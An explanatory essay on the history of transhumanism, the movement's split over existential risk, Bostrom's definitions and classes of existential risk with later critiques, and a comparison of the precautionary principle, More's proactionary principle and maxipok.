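# Transhumanism, existential risk and the dispute over posthuman values

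## Transhumanism and how it came to divide

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Its supporters look to genetic engineering, drugs that sharpen memory or lift mood, implants, artificial intelligence and, more speculatively, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. British scientists set out much of the programme in the 1920s, and a small group in California turned it into an organised movement with a stated creed around 1990. It has since gained academic defenders and wealthy backers in Silicon Valley, but its supporters remain divided over the dangers of the technology. Some of its leading philosophers came to think that the technologies they hoped for might also destroy humanity and that governments would have to help control them, while other transhumanists distrusted both these fears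 and the proposed controls.

In 1990 Max More, the British-born philosopher who led the Californian group, defined transhumanism to cover any philosophy of life that seeks to continue and accelerate "the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its human form, guided by "life-promoting" values. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More compares this with a later definition from the Transhumanist FAQ, which many members of the movement helped to write. The FAQ defines transhumanism as the view that fundamental improvement of the human condition is possible and desirable, especially by making the technologies for it widely available. More finds that the two definitions broadly agree, but they differ on what should advance, and people who agree on every technical forecast can disagree about that. The 1990 definition is about the advance of intelligent life, with humanity as one stage, while the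 FAQ is about improving the human condition for the benefit of human beings.

### Posthumans and futurists

Most transhumanists use "posthuman" for an enhanced descendant of present humans. Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher at the centre of the later dispute, defines a posthuman as having at least one capacity far beyond what any present human can reach. More describes posthumans as beings who no longer suffer disease, ageing or inevitable death, and who choose the form of their own bodies. They need not have biological bodies, since most transhumanists think a mind consists in what its parts do and could run on other materials.

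In the humanities, "posthumanism" usually means critical posthumanism, a school that rejects the human being as the centre and measure of value and has no programme of enhancement. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, traces it to two complaints against humanism: that its supposedly universal human being left out women and colonised and enslaved peoples, and that its picture of humans as an exception to nature encouraged them to wreck it. Critical posthumanists describe the human being as one of many products of a web of forces and relations that nobody controls. On this account, people were never the sovereign individuals humanists took them for, so they need no new technology to become posthuman. Writers of this school tend to regard transhumanism as an opponent. Taillandier, in *Cyborgs, Selfish Genes, Moral machines*, notes that one common label for transhumanism is "ultra humanism".

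"Posthuman" can also mean a being outside human society. Farman finds this idea in transhumanist forecasts of a machine intelligence that becomes an independent force in the universe and makes humans obsolete. Bostrom defines the posthuman by capacity rather than independence, so a 300-year-old woman with a perfect memory would qualify even if she remained part of human society, voting and arguing with her neighbours. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined a sharper break as early as 1929. He forecast that redesigned humans would settle in space and that the Earth might become a "human zoo" whose inhabitants do not realise they are being watched.

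"Futurist" needs a similar warning. The capitalized word refers to the movement that the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti founded in 1909, which prized speed, struggle and machines. The lower-case word means anyone who thinks about the future. Transhumanists have mostly used the lower-case sense, even where their titles suggest otherwise. A transhumanist book from 1973 is subtitled *A Futurist Manifesto*, and More called his founding essay of 1990 "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy".

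### From Huxley to the Extropians

Historians of transhumanism disagree about where to begin. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) goes back to the Epic of Gilgamesh and gives most weight to the Enlightenment. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024) starts after the First World War with Bernal and the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, two socialists who expected artificial wombs, longer lives and the colonisation of space, and thought these changes would require the end of capitalism. The later start makes clear, as the longer history does not, that transhumanism began on the political left and became associated with free markets only afterwards.

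Julian Huxley, an English biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. In a 1957 essay he proposed it as a name for the belief that the human species can transcend itself as a whole. His version was more modest than Bernal's. He wrote of "man remaining man" and doubted that people would leave the Earth for a very long time. Farman points out that Huxley discussed spiritual development in the essay and made no technological predictions. Huxley was also a committed eugenicist who wanted international bodies to promote population control. More maintains that the modern movement coined the term independently and learned of Huxley's usage only years later. More is testifying about his own coinage, but his account is plausible because Huxley's transhumanism differed in content from the modern movement's.

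A closer ancestor is Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, an Iranian-American writer who taught at the New School in New York and renamed himself FM-2030. He led a group of optimists called the UpWingers and wrote the 1973 "manifesto". He used "transhuman" as short for "transitional human", someone whose technology and way of life link them to the posthuman era. The signs he listed included prostheses, in vitro fertilisation, constant travel and the rejection of traditional family values. Bostrom fairly objects that FM-2030 never explained why having a nose job and flying often would bring a person closer to posthumanity. His politics are of more lasting interest because they contained a tension. He expected computer networks to let everyone take part directly in decisions, making government superfluous. Yet he also called it "primitive" to leave reproduction to individuals, and wanted a centre sponsored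 by the United Nations to plan it.

Max More removed that ambiguity. In 1988 he and Tom W. Bell, then students at the University of Southern California, started the magazine *Extropy*, and the Extropy Institute followed. Bell coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. It stands for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Extropianism combined transhumanism with libertarian politics. Its early principles included "boundless expansion", "self-transformation", "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order". The last came from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that markets coordinate people without anyone in charge. According to Bell and Taillandier, most Extropians went further than Hayek and wanted private firms to take over defence, police and money. Bell proposed a settlement in international waters, beyond the reach of any state. The Observer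 (1995) described a subculture with its own T-shirts, handshakes and adopted names, including that of More, who had been Max O'Connor.

By its third version, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) had replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society", a principle that allows many kinds of institution as long as people may leave them. More still opposed planners, rejecting "coercive central control by self-proclaimed experts" because, he argued, no group of experts can understand a whole society of people like themselves. He discussed danger only briefly. He wrote that Extropians favour "careful and cautious development" of powerful technologies and, two sentences later, that they favour "surging ahead", but he did not say which should give way when the two conflict.

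### The turn towards catastrophe

In February 1998 Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, announced the World Transhumanist Association, which he founded with the British utilitarian David Pearce. Bostrom (1998), in *Announcement*, said it aimed to turn transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline and promised to make the public aware of "the benefits, but also the risks" of the technologies. He later added that the founders wanted a home for transhumanists of every political colour, free of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier gatherings. The association existed alongside the Extropy Institute for years, although Farman dates its founding to the institute's dissolution. The institute was still active in 2004, when its online summit led to More's proactionary principle, a rule that protects the freedom to innovate. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members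 in more than 100 countries, and it later took the name Humanity+.

Its leading figures wanted a larger role for government than the Extropians did. James Hughes, a sociologist who became its secretary, argued for a "democratic transhumanism" in which the state checks that new technologies are safe and makes them available to everyone. Bostrom thought that states should subsidise beneficial enhancements and outlaw harmful ones. Both groups still thought enhancement was good, but they disagreed about how to distribute and regulate it.

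In 2002, Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for a danger that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Two technologies that transhumanists favored ranked high on his list of such dangers: machines more intelligent than people, and nanotechnology that could build things atom by atom. As Bell and Taillandier describe his political argument, humanity normally learns to manage a technology through its accidents, but it could not learn from one that killed everyone. Firms have little to gain from preventing such accidents, because the benefit goes mostly to people who are not yet customers. States would therefore have to coordinate, and they might override the sovereignty of a country that refused if the survival of humankind was at stake. The Extropians had expected much the same technologies but had concluded that states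 should not interfere.

Transhumanists were already concerned about the dangers of new technology before 2002. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, helped to set up the Foresight Institute in 1986 partly to work towards its safe use. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that humanity should give up research in artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetics. After 2002 transhumanists gave these dangers higher priority. In 2005 Bostrom became director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied both human enhancement and existential risk, and by 2009 the Transhumanist Declaration listed the reduction of existential risks among its urgent priorities. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres have since included this line of work in what they call TESCREAL, a bundle of seven movements that they treat as one ideology.

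In More's view, the shift came as more people took the technologies seriously. While most thought them fanciful, transhumanists had to argue that they were possible and worth wanting; afterwards, there was room to consider what might go wrong. He welcomes this up to a point, but warns that a heavy and persistent focus on catastrophe can make it seem inevitable and, to some people, even desirable. He also grants that the risk-minded transhumanists, unlike Joy, still want strong technological progress. Both sides of the division therefore support technology, since the more powerful someone expects a technology to be, the more reason they have to want it as well as to fear it.

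Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, has traced the same change through the futures that transhumanists imagine. In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* she distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative pictures of the posthuman. Their themes range from revolutionary change, through gradual progress by the ethical use of enhancement, to reducing existential risk in order to preserve intelligence and civilisation. Even people who expect to outgrow the human species have a strong motive to be conservative in the meantime if they believe that an immense future is within reach and that one mistake could forfeit it.

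A second study asks who or what is supposed to bring the posthuman future about. Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, draws mainly on American sources from the 1960s onward and identifies three kinds of future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. She also finds three ideas of what drives history:

- the unlimited liberty of individuals who remake themselves with technology, which fits the Promethean future;
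- the power of markets to put scattered knowledge in order, which fits the spontaneous one;
- the rational adding-up of individual interests over the long term, which fits the scalar one.

All three, in her view, are liberal ideas, and they partly conflict. The scheme sorts ideas better than people, since More's early principles combine self-transformation with spontaneous order and so place him under two of the headings. Bostrom's writing on existential risk is the clearest case of the scalar kind, because it weighs the interests of a very large number of possible future people. In practice, a person who wants to remake herself needs only to be left alone, and a market requires only that people be free to trade, but the scalar kind requires somebody to add up people's interests and act on the total.

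### What the parties disagree about

In 1998 More offered members of the movement two definitions that separate the factual claim from the value judgment. Under the first, fundamental change in the human condition is both possible and desirable. The second, for anyone who wants a neutral term, includes only the forecast that human beings could extend their lives, raise their intelligence and redesign themselves within the next couple of centuries. Many "bioconservatives", who oppose using technology to expand human capacities, accept that forecast but reject the goal. This is a disagreement about values, which no experiment would settle. Bostrom remarks that they worry more about the technology succeeding than about it failing.

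Other disputes are about facts. When Joy called for whole fields of research to stop, some critics answered that a ban would increase the danger by driving the work underground or into less hesitant countries. The record of earlier bans bears on that prediction. Many claims mix facts and values. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* objects to describing transhumanism as a study of promises and dangers, because transhumanists already believe that enhancement will do more good than harm. That belief combines a forecast with a judgement about how much each result matters, and evidence can correct only the forecast.

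Three questions divide the parties, and each is partly about facts and partly about values. The first is how much risk people should accept for the sake of a posthuman future. The likelihood of disaster is a matter of fact, however hard to estimate. But suppose two people agree that a project has one chance in a hundred of ending humanity and a good chance of ending death from old age. They may still disagree over whether to go ahead, because one counts only the people now alive and the other also counts everyone who would never be born if humanity ended.

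How bad it would be to lose a posthuman future depends on what would make that future good, and transhumanists disagree about this. More wants perpetual improvement with no final state. Pearce wants technology to abolish suffering in both animals and people. Bostrom suggests that human biology may put extremely worthwhile ways of living and feeling out of reach, and that this is a reason to develop the means to explore them. According to More, transhumanists are further apart on the foundations of ethics than on the nature of mind or knowledge, with some starting from virtue and others from the consequences of actions.

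The remaining question is who may decide. Bell and Taillandier argue that transhumanists of all persuasions give the leading role to an elite of scientists, entrepreneurs or, eventually, machines. The charge fits Bernal, who expected an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence", and it has some force against Bostrom, who has discussed a single decision-making authority at the highest level, possibly an artificial one. It fits the Extropians less well, at least as they described themselves, since they wanted individuals to experiment on their own behalf and leave others free to refuse. The dispute is again partly about facts. Max More holds that no central body can know enough to direct a society, while Bostrom holds that trial and error fails when the first error is fatal, and both could be right. Even if they settled that, they would still have to say whether some people may gamble with everyone's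 future without everyone's consent.

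## What Bostrom means by existential risk

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second part of the definition depends on what intelligent life has the potential to become, and Bostrom's answer in 2002 came from transhumanism. The paper cites the Transhumanist FAQ in its account of a posthuman society, and it appeared in a journal that the World Transhumanist Association had founded as the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

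### Scope, intensity and permanence

Bostrom defines existential risks as those that are global in scope and terminal in intensity. Scope is the number of people at risk. A risk can be personal, local or global, and a global one affects all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly each person at risk would fare. People can recover from an endurable disaster or cope with it, but a terminal one kills them, or cripples them so that they irreversibly lose most of their potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to". Death, severe brain damage and a life sentence are terminal for one person, and genocide is terminal for a people. Probability affects how seriously to take a risk but not how to classify it.

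Bostrom classes some terrible global events as endurable, including a deep worldwide recession, a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years. He adds that an endurable risk may still be unacceptable, but it falls outside his definition of existential risk because humanity could eventually recover. Readers sometimes overlook this requirement that the harm be permanent. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the humanities book *Calamity Theory*, applies the definition to totalitarian attempts to remake human nature, which Hannah Arendt saw at work in the concentration camps. Under Bostrom's definition, such a regime would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity could never escape its effects.

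He also defines risk relative to what people know at the time. Some of those who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the bomb's first test as the first man-made existential risk, because nobody could rule it out at the time. He excludes a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan because it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential, but includes an all-out war between the United States and Russia because it might.

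### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

In a *bang*, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or design. Bostrom lists the possible causes roughly in order of probability, starting with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and nuclear war. Next are a badly programmed superintelligence, which might turn the solar system into a calculating device because somebody had asked it to solve a mathematical problem, and an engineered virus. Asteroids and runaway global warming come last. Bostrom says explicitly that this category assumes being alive is not worse than not existing, since otherwise collective suicide would not be a disaster.

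In a *crunch*, human life continues but humanity permanently loses its chance to develop into posthumanity, meaning a society of posthumans. Civilisation might collapse after using up the easily reached coal, oil and ores, so that the survivors could not rebuild. A religious or ecological movement might take over the world and use surveillance or mind control to stop technological progress for good. Or the step to posthumanity might prove too difficult, which Bostrom calls "technological arrest". He thought crunches much less likely than bangs.

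A *shriek* is a future in which some form of posthumanity arrives but realises only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. If engineers copied one person's mind into a computer, and that mind improved itself so fast that it outstripped everyone else and stopped them from following, the posthuman world would reflect one egoist's preferences. A small group that chose the goals of the first superintelligence could produce a similar result. Bostrom admits that nobody can identify every shriek without knowing what is desirable, and he leaves that question open. If a desirable future has to include most people now alive, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a shriek, since nearly all of them would be dead by then.

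In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises but evolves gradually and irrevocably until the things we value have disappeared or only traces of them remain. The eventual exhaustion of the universe's usable energy does not count, because humanity would by then have realised a good part of its potential.

Every class except the bang therefore depends on posthumanity: humanity never reaches it, reaches a poor version of it, or reaches it and then loses what made it worth having. Bostrom notes that, as he defines the term, failing to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster. He concludes that without technology humanity's chances of avoiding existential risk would be nil. This conclusion follows largely from his definition, although it sounds like a forecast.

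### From posthumanity to technological maturity

In his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom revised his definition and classes of existential risk. He now defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth or a lasting and drastic loss of its potential for "desirable future development". The word "premature" allows for the fact that everything ends eventually, and "desirable" shows that the potential meant is potential for good.

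He also replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity" as the point of reference. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and its control over nature are close to the highest that anyone could feasibly achieve. The new classes correspond roughly to the old ones:

| 2002 | What happens | 2013 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out suddenly | Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity |
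| Crunch | Human life continues but never becomes posthuman | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity |
| Shriek | Posthumanity takes an extremely narrow form | Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irreparably flawed way |
| Whimper | Posthumanity gradually loses what we value | Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then ruins them |

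A civilisation can reach maturity, which concerns its capabilities, without its members becoming posthuman. In principle, people with ordinary bodies and lifespans could own machines that gave them nearly complete control over nature. If they refused ever to become posthuman, their future would have counted as a crunch under Bostrom's 2002 scheme. Under his 2013 scheme they have not stagnated, though their future might still count as flawed realisation if they wasted their capabilities. The later scheme is therefore easier for non-transhumanists to accept, but Bostrom had not changed his mind about enhancement. He remarked in the 2013 paper that permanently ruling out any deep change in human biological nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

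Neither version includes a way to measure potential. Greaves (2023), a philosopher at Oxford, considers several in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Greaves rejects equating humanity's potential with the best future still possible, using the example of a global dictatorship that has about a 1 per cent chance of falling. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, so by this measure humanity has lost nothing, yet the takeover is plainly the sort of event the term is meant to describe. Measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity followed the best available policy also fails, since people worry about permanent dictatorship precisely because they do not expect humanity to follow that policy.

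She concludes that "potential" has to mean something like expected value, the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Let V be the value of the future, C the event in question, and X the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. In a simple version, C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given X)],

where α is a large fraction. She suggests 90 per cent, but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. In words, the event must destroy most of the value that extinction would destroy. If a free future is worth 100 units, and both extinction and a future under the dictator are worth nothing, the takeover cuts the expected value from somewhere near 100 to about 1 and easily qualifies.

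The simple version is flawed because it can count learning about a catastrophe as a catastrophe. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent and people later find out. The future then looks far worse, so the discovery is a catastrophe under the formula, even though the takeover did the damage. Greaves prefers to ask what an event would cause rather than what it would reveal.

Greaves also shows that an event can be as bad as an existential catastrophe without meeting Bostrom's definition, which requires the loss to be permanent. In her example, a sadist creates and tortures more people this century than would ever have lived after 2200, then dies, and the world returns to normal. The loss of expected value could equal that of extinction, but the definition excludes the case because the harm is temporary. Greaves thinks this exclusion may be sensible, since the cases that worry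 people in practice all involve lasting loss.

### Maxipok

Bostrom's practical rule, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He argues that people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole should usually make reducing the probability of such a disaster their first priority, because the loss would be so large. He thought it would be misguided to put that probability below 25 per cent, though he called this a subjective opinion.

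Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Bostrom points out that no act can remove every existential risk, since a bubble of altered vacuum from a distant galaxy could in theory destroy the Earth at any moment. Extinction is therefore the worst outcome of every act, and maximin would imply choosing whatever is most enjoyable in the meantime, which Bostrom takes to mean partying. Maxipok does not imply avoiding technology either, because an outcome in which technological development stops permanently is not okay.

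Maxipok also doesn't specify how good an okay outcome should be. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi, who share Bostrom's concern for the distant future, base their main objection on this gap. They imagine that terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 per cent risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If the future without the government is worth 100 units, the government adds 1 unit by preventing extinction and removes 5 by making the surviving future worse, for a net loss of 4 units. Under maxipok, the government should still be created because it removes the extinction risk.

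Bostrom had partly anticipated this. MacAskill and Assadi report that he considered the concept of existential risk most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually approach the best possible course, in which case a slightly worse start would hardly matter. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that they would, because a dictator who permanently controlled the world might want anything from the best outcome to the worst, and might never care to find out what was good.

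A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post attacking the rule, replied that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false, and that the real target is the stronger claim that nearly everyone trying to do good impartially should adopt it. This is fair to Bostrom, who called maxipok "a prima facie suggestion" and acknowledged other moral aims. But a rule of thumb can still lead to bad choices. As the world government example shows, maxipok does so when a measure slightly reduces the risk of catastrophe by making every surviving future noticeably worse.

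### The transhumanist purpose

A year after the paper on existential risk, Bostrom (2003) explained in *Transhumanist Values* how safety fits into the transhumanist programme. He wrote that the core value is having the opportunity to explore the transhuman and posthuman realms, the ways of living and feeling that he thinks human biology may put out of reach.

Bostrom sets three conditions for exploring posthuman ways of being: technological progress, wide access and global security. Technological progress is necessary because ageing, disease and weak memories are difficult to overcome without advanced tools. Wide access means that, ideally, everybody should have the chance to become posthuman. He insists that new posthumans should not replace existing people, and compares such a replacement to painlessly killing six billion people and substituting six billion similar ones, which he thinks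 everyone should resist. On global security, he repeats his definition of existential risk word for word and calls it the one kind of catastrophe that people must avoid "at any cost". Security is the most fundamental condition because nobody will be able to explore posthuman ways of being if humanity dies out or permanently loses its ability to develop.

The essay treats safety as a means to a posthuman future. People who don't share that goal have their own reasons to oppose extinction, and a bioconservative can fear nuclear war as much as any transhumanist. But the essay helps to explain why Bostrom's 2002 classification of risks is based on whether humanity reaches posthumanity as well as whether it survives, and why he counts permanent refusal of technology as a disaster alongside its reckless use. Transhumanists who accept his definition have a reason to slow down when a technology might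 kill everyone, and an equally strong reason to resist any halt that might be permanent.

Bostrom notes that some people prefer to stay as they are, and says that each person should have the right to choose which enhancements to use, if any. He objects to refusal only when it permanently closes off the option for everyone. It is less clear what he should say if everyone freely chose to stay human.

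### Three test cases

Suppose that ten billion people at a time live free, healthy lives of about eighty years, without ever enhancing themselves, for a million years. Some 125 trillion people would have lived well. Bostrom's 2002 definition of a crunch requires that something thwart humanity's potential. If a world government had kept these people unenhanced by force or conditioning, that would be a crunch, and Bostrom gives *Brave New World* as an example. If every generation could have changed course but decided against it, nothing would have thwarted their potential, so it would not be a crunch. The 2013 definition of permanent stagnation, however, depends only on whether humanity ever reaches technological maturity. If these people also declined the technology that maturity requires, their history would count as an existential catastrophe.

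Bostrom's successors disagree about such cases. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* raises the question of whether a catastrophe has to be a specific event, and Greaves allows that it may. If so, never settling space would not be a catastrophe, because it is something that fails to happen. An event that made settlement much less likely could still be one. In a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one participant hesitated to call the loss of a small chance of colonising the galaxy a catastrophe. Another replied that this was exactly what Bostrom meant, and that the term normally covers a halt to progress even in a future with "good lives for billions of people".

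The second participant is right about Bostrom's usage, but that usage is hard to reconcile with his own grid. The grid defines a terminal disaster as one that robs its victims of the sort of life they aspire to, and these people have that life. To call their history a catastrophe, Bostrom has to say that they missed something much better, perhaps something they would have wanted had they understood it. Whether they did depends on how much better a future can get. MacAskill and Assadi describe a utopia of a hundred billion happy, free people on an unspoiled Earth or beyond it. By common-sense intuition, they say, no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guarantee of that utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of the better future and a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction. Their utopia keeps advancing in science and technology, while the contented civilisation may not. But anyone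 who shares the intuition will suspect that the contented civilisation has already achieved a large part of what is worth achieving, in which case its potential has not been drastically curtailed.

A war that kills seven people in every eight but leaves the rest able to rebuild is a global endurable disaster, not an existential one. Bostrom writes that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst plagues and wars of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Maxipok gives weight to such a war only so far as it raises the chance of extinction or permanent collapse. The definition therefore puts a war that kills billions in a less severe category than a peaceful history in which nobody dies early and nobody is enhanced. Bostrom can reply that the category is not a complete measure of badness, and he does say that endurable risks may be very serious,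 a qualification that matters when people use the concept to set priorities.

After the war, nobody would know whether civilisation was going to recover. Easily mined fuel and ore might be gone, but surviving books and machines would make rebuilding faster than the original development. Under Greaves's formula, the war's classification depends on the probability of recovery. If recovery is 90 per cent likely and would restore everything, the war has destroyed about a tenth of the expected value of the future and does not count as an existential catastrophe. If recovery is 5 per cent likely, it does. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that it is hard to imagine a collapse or a tyranny so final that someone maximising expected value would give up on an astronomically good future, and that even the 2008 financial crisis may have carried some risk of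 premature extinction. Recoverable and existential disasters therefore differ in degree, although the definition makes them look like different kinds of event.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers a posthuman world that has lost what we value. In his scenario, minds that run on computers could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve far faster than people do. Some, whom he calls "hobbyists", would spend part of their resources on enjoyable activities that bring no competitive advantage. Others would spend everything on growth. If property rights held almost perfectly, the hobbyists would keep what they had but own a shrinking share of the whole; otherwise they would die out. The remaining activities might not involve any consciousness. By Bostrom's 2013 standards, this civilisation could be fully mature, with its productivity near the maximum, and still be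 an existential catastrophe. His discussion of such outcomes, which he calls "whimpers", shows that he neither treats technological power as good in itself nor welcomes every posthuman future.

The harder question is whose values count as "what we value". Our descendants might be conscious, intelligent and very happy, but have no interest in music, friendship or anything else that people care about today. Under Bostrom's 2002 wording, this looks like a whimper. Greaves would not call it a catastrophe on those grounds alone. She thinks the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe if its successors, whether another species or artificial minds, have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. Bostrom wants to explore values beyond present human understanding and also to prevent present values from disappearing, but his definition does not specify how much of those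 present values must survive.

Bostrom proposes that society could tax the minds that care only for growth to protect the hobbyists, but a rival society without the tax would eventually outcompete it. The tax might therefore work only under what he calls a singleton, a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation. A world government could be one, but a stable world government with mistaken convictions is also among his main examples of both a crunch and a shriek. He says a singleton could be democratic and contain many different groups and ways of life, and he leaves open whether one will ever form.

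## Embrace or constrain technology: three rules compared

Transhumanists debating dangerous technology mostly appeal to or oppose one of three rules. The precautionary principle restricts an activity when serious harm is possible but unproven. Max More's proactionary principle protects the freedom to innovate and weighs the losses from restriction as well as the harm a technology might do. Bostrom's maxipok gives priority to avoiding existential catastrophe. The rules differ over who must prove what and which losses count, so two people who are equally hopeful about a technology can still reach opposite verdicts on it.

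### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle seems to have begun in Germany as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and governments later wrote it into international environmental treaties. They never agreed on a single wording. In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), More finds three elements in every version: an activity might harm people or the environment, scientists are unsure about cause and effect, and precautionary measures may be justified anyway.

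The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. It covers only threats of "serious or irreversible damage", and it states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The Wingspread Declaration, which scholars and campaigners drew up in the late 1990s, is stronger. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, does not require measures to be cost-effective, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Max More adds a still stronger wording, under which society would permit no new technology until science had proved it harmless. He does not attribute that wording to anyone, and it goes far beyond what governments agreed to at Rio.

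More's main complaint is that believers in precaution imagine the worst about acting and assume that not acting is safe. Richer nations tend to have healthier citizens, so a rule that slows economic growth can shorten lives. He also objects that campaigners fear synthetic chemicals while ignoring natural ones, which account for almost all of people's exposure to dangerous chemicals. These objections count much more against the Wingspread wording than the Rio wording, which already requires a measure to be worth its cost. Yet More concludes that every version is skewed against progress. For the weaker Rio version, that can only be a claim about how officials and campaigners use it. One of his examples is Alar, a chemical that apple growers lost the use of in 1989 after a public scare about cancer. That was three years before the Rio Declaration, so it is poor evidence about the effects of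 the Rio wording.

### The proactionary principle

More starts from the claim that people's freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". Anyone who assesses a technology should therefore rely on science rather than "collective emotional reactions", count lost opportunities as fully as direct effects, and favour measures in proportion to the probability and size of the harm. His version of July 2005 has ten components, of which five decide most cases:

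- *Freedom to innovate*: the burden of proof falls on those who propose restrictions.
- *Triage*: known and proven threats to health and the environment take precedence over hypothetical ones.
- *Symmetrical treatment*: people should judge technological risks on the same basis as natural risks, and count the benefits of technology in full.
- *Proportionality*: a restriction deserves consideration only if the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable. If the activity also has benefits, decision makers should discount the harm according to how feasible it would be to adapt to it.
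- *Prioritisation*: threats to human and other intelligent life come before threats to other species, immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible effects before passing ones.

The others mostly concern procedure, such as using review panels, hearing from everyone affected and setting a date to reconsider the decision.

Econlib (2007), an economics site, picked out triage and symmetrical treatment as the best parts, but the two are hard to apply together. Symmetrical treatment requires ignoring where a risk comes from, while triage gives priority to risks with a track record. Infection, famine and ageing have much longer records than any new machine, so anyone who applies triage strictly will discount the dangers of new technology almost every time, even if they mean to be even-handed.

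More's drafts of the principle moved slightly towards caution. In the first, he derived duties that applied only "when restrictive measures are proposed". By July 2005 the duties also applied to people deciding whether to "develop, deploy, or restrict" a technology. That November More circulated an "almost-final" text and said the principle was now central to a book he was halfway through writing. The technology writer Kevin Kelly took up the principle on his blog, The Technium. He stresses that in a fast-changing environment the status quo has "hidden substantial penalties" that may take time to appear.

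### One technology under each rule

Suppose a new technology would cure several major diseases but has a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction. If its developers spent ten years on safety before launching it, the chance would fall to 0.5 per cent. Everyone accepts these figures, and the choice is whether to launch now or in ten years.

The strong precautionary principle forbids a launch now, however large the benefits. It also forbids one in ten years, because a 0.5 per cent risk is still a threat of harm and the developers still cannot prove that the technology is safe. Yet a ban also threatens human health, since people will go on dying of the diseases. If a ban counts as an activity, its proponents would have to prove it harmless too, and the principle would forbid both courses. The principle therefore settles the choice only if holding back counts as doing nothing.

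The Rio Declaration's wording clearly applies, since no damage is more serious or irreversible than extinction. But its purpose is to stop people from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse, and nobody disputes the figures here. The remaining question is whether a ten-year delay is cost-effective, and the Declaration provides no method for working that out.

The components of the proactionary principle support different decisions. Triage favours launching now, because the diseases are proven and the extinction is hypothetical. Proportionality depends on whether 1 per cent is a "significant" probability. It seems significant, since nobody would board an aircraft with a 1 per cent chance of crashing. If it is, the principle's usual discount for harms that people can adapt to would not apply, because nobody can adapt to extinction. Prioritisation supports treating the patients, whose danger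 is immediate and certain, but also supports delay, because extinction is irreversible.

More does not say which component should take priority, but he does favour the measure with the highest expected value. Delay reduces extinction risk by half a percentage point, which saves 40 million lives in expectation with about eight billion people alive. The developers should therefore delay if fewer than 40 million lives would be lost over ten years without the technology, or four million a year, and launch if more would be lost. If the calculation also includes a trillion future people who would never be born if humanity died out, delay saves about five billion lives in expectation. Launching would then be right only if delay meant losing some 500 million lives a year, about eight times as many as are now lost to all causes. Including future people can therefore change the answer even when the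 forecasts and people's enthusiasm for technology stay the same.

Maxipok favours waiting because waiting raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 99 to 99.5 per cent. The cures count only if they affect that chance. This resembles strong precaution, but maxipok allows the developers to launch after ten years even though some risk remains, and under it, refusing for ever could itself be a catastrophe.

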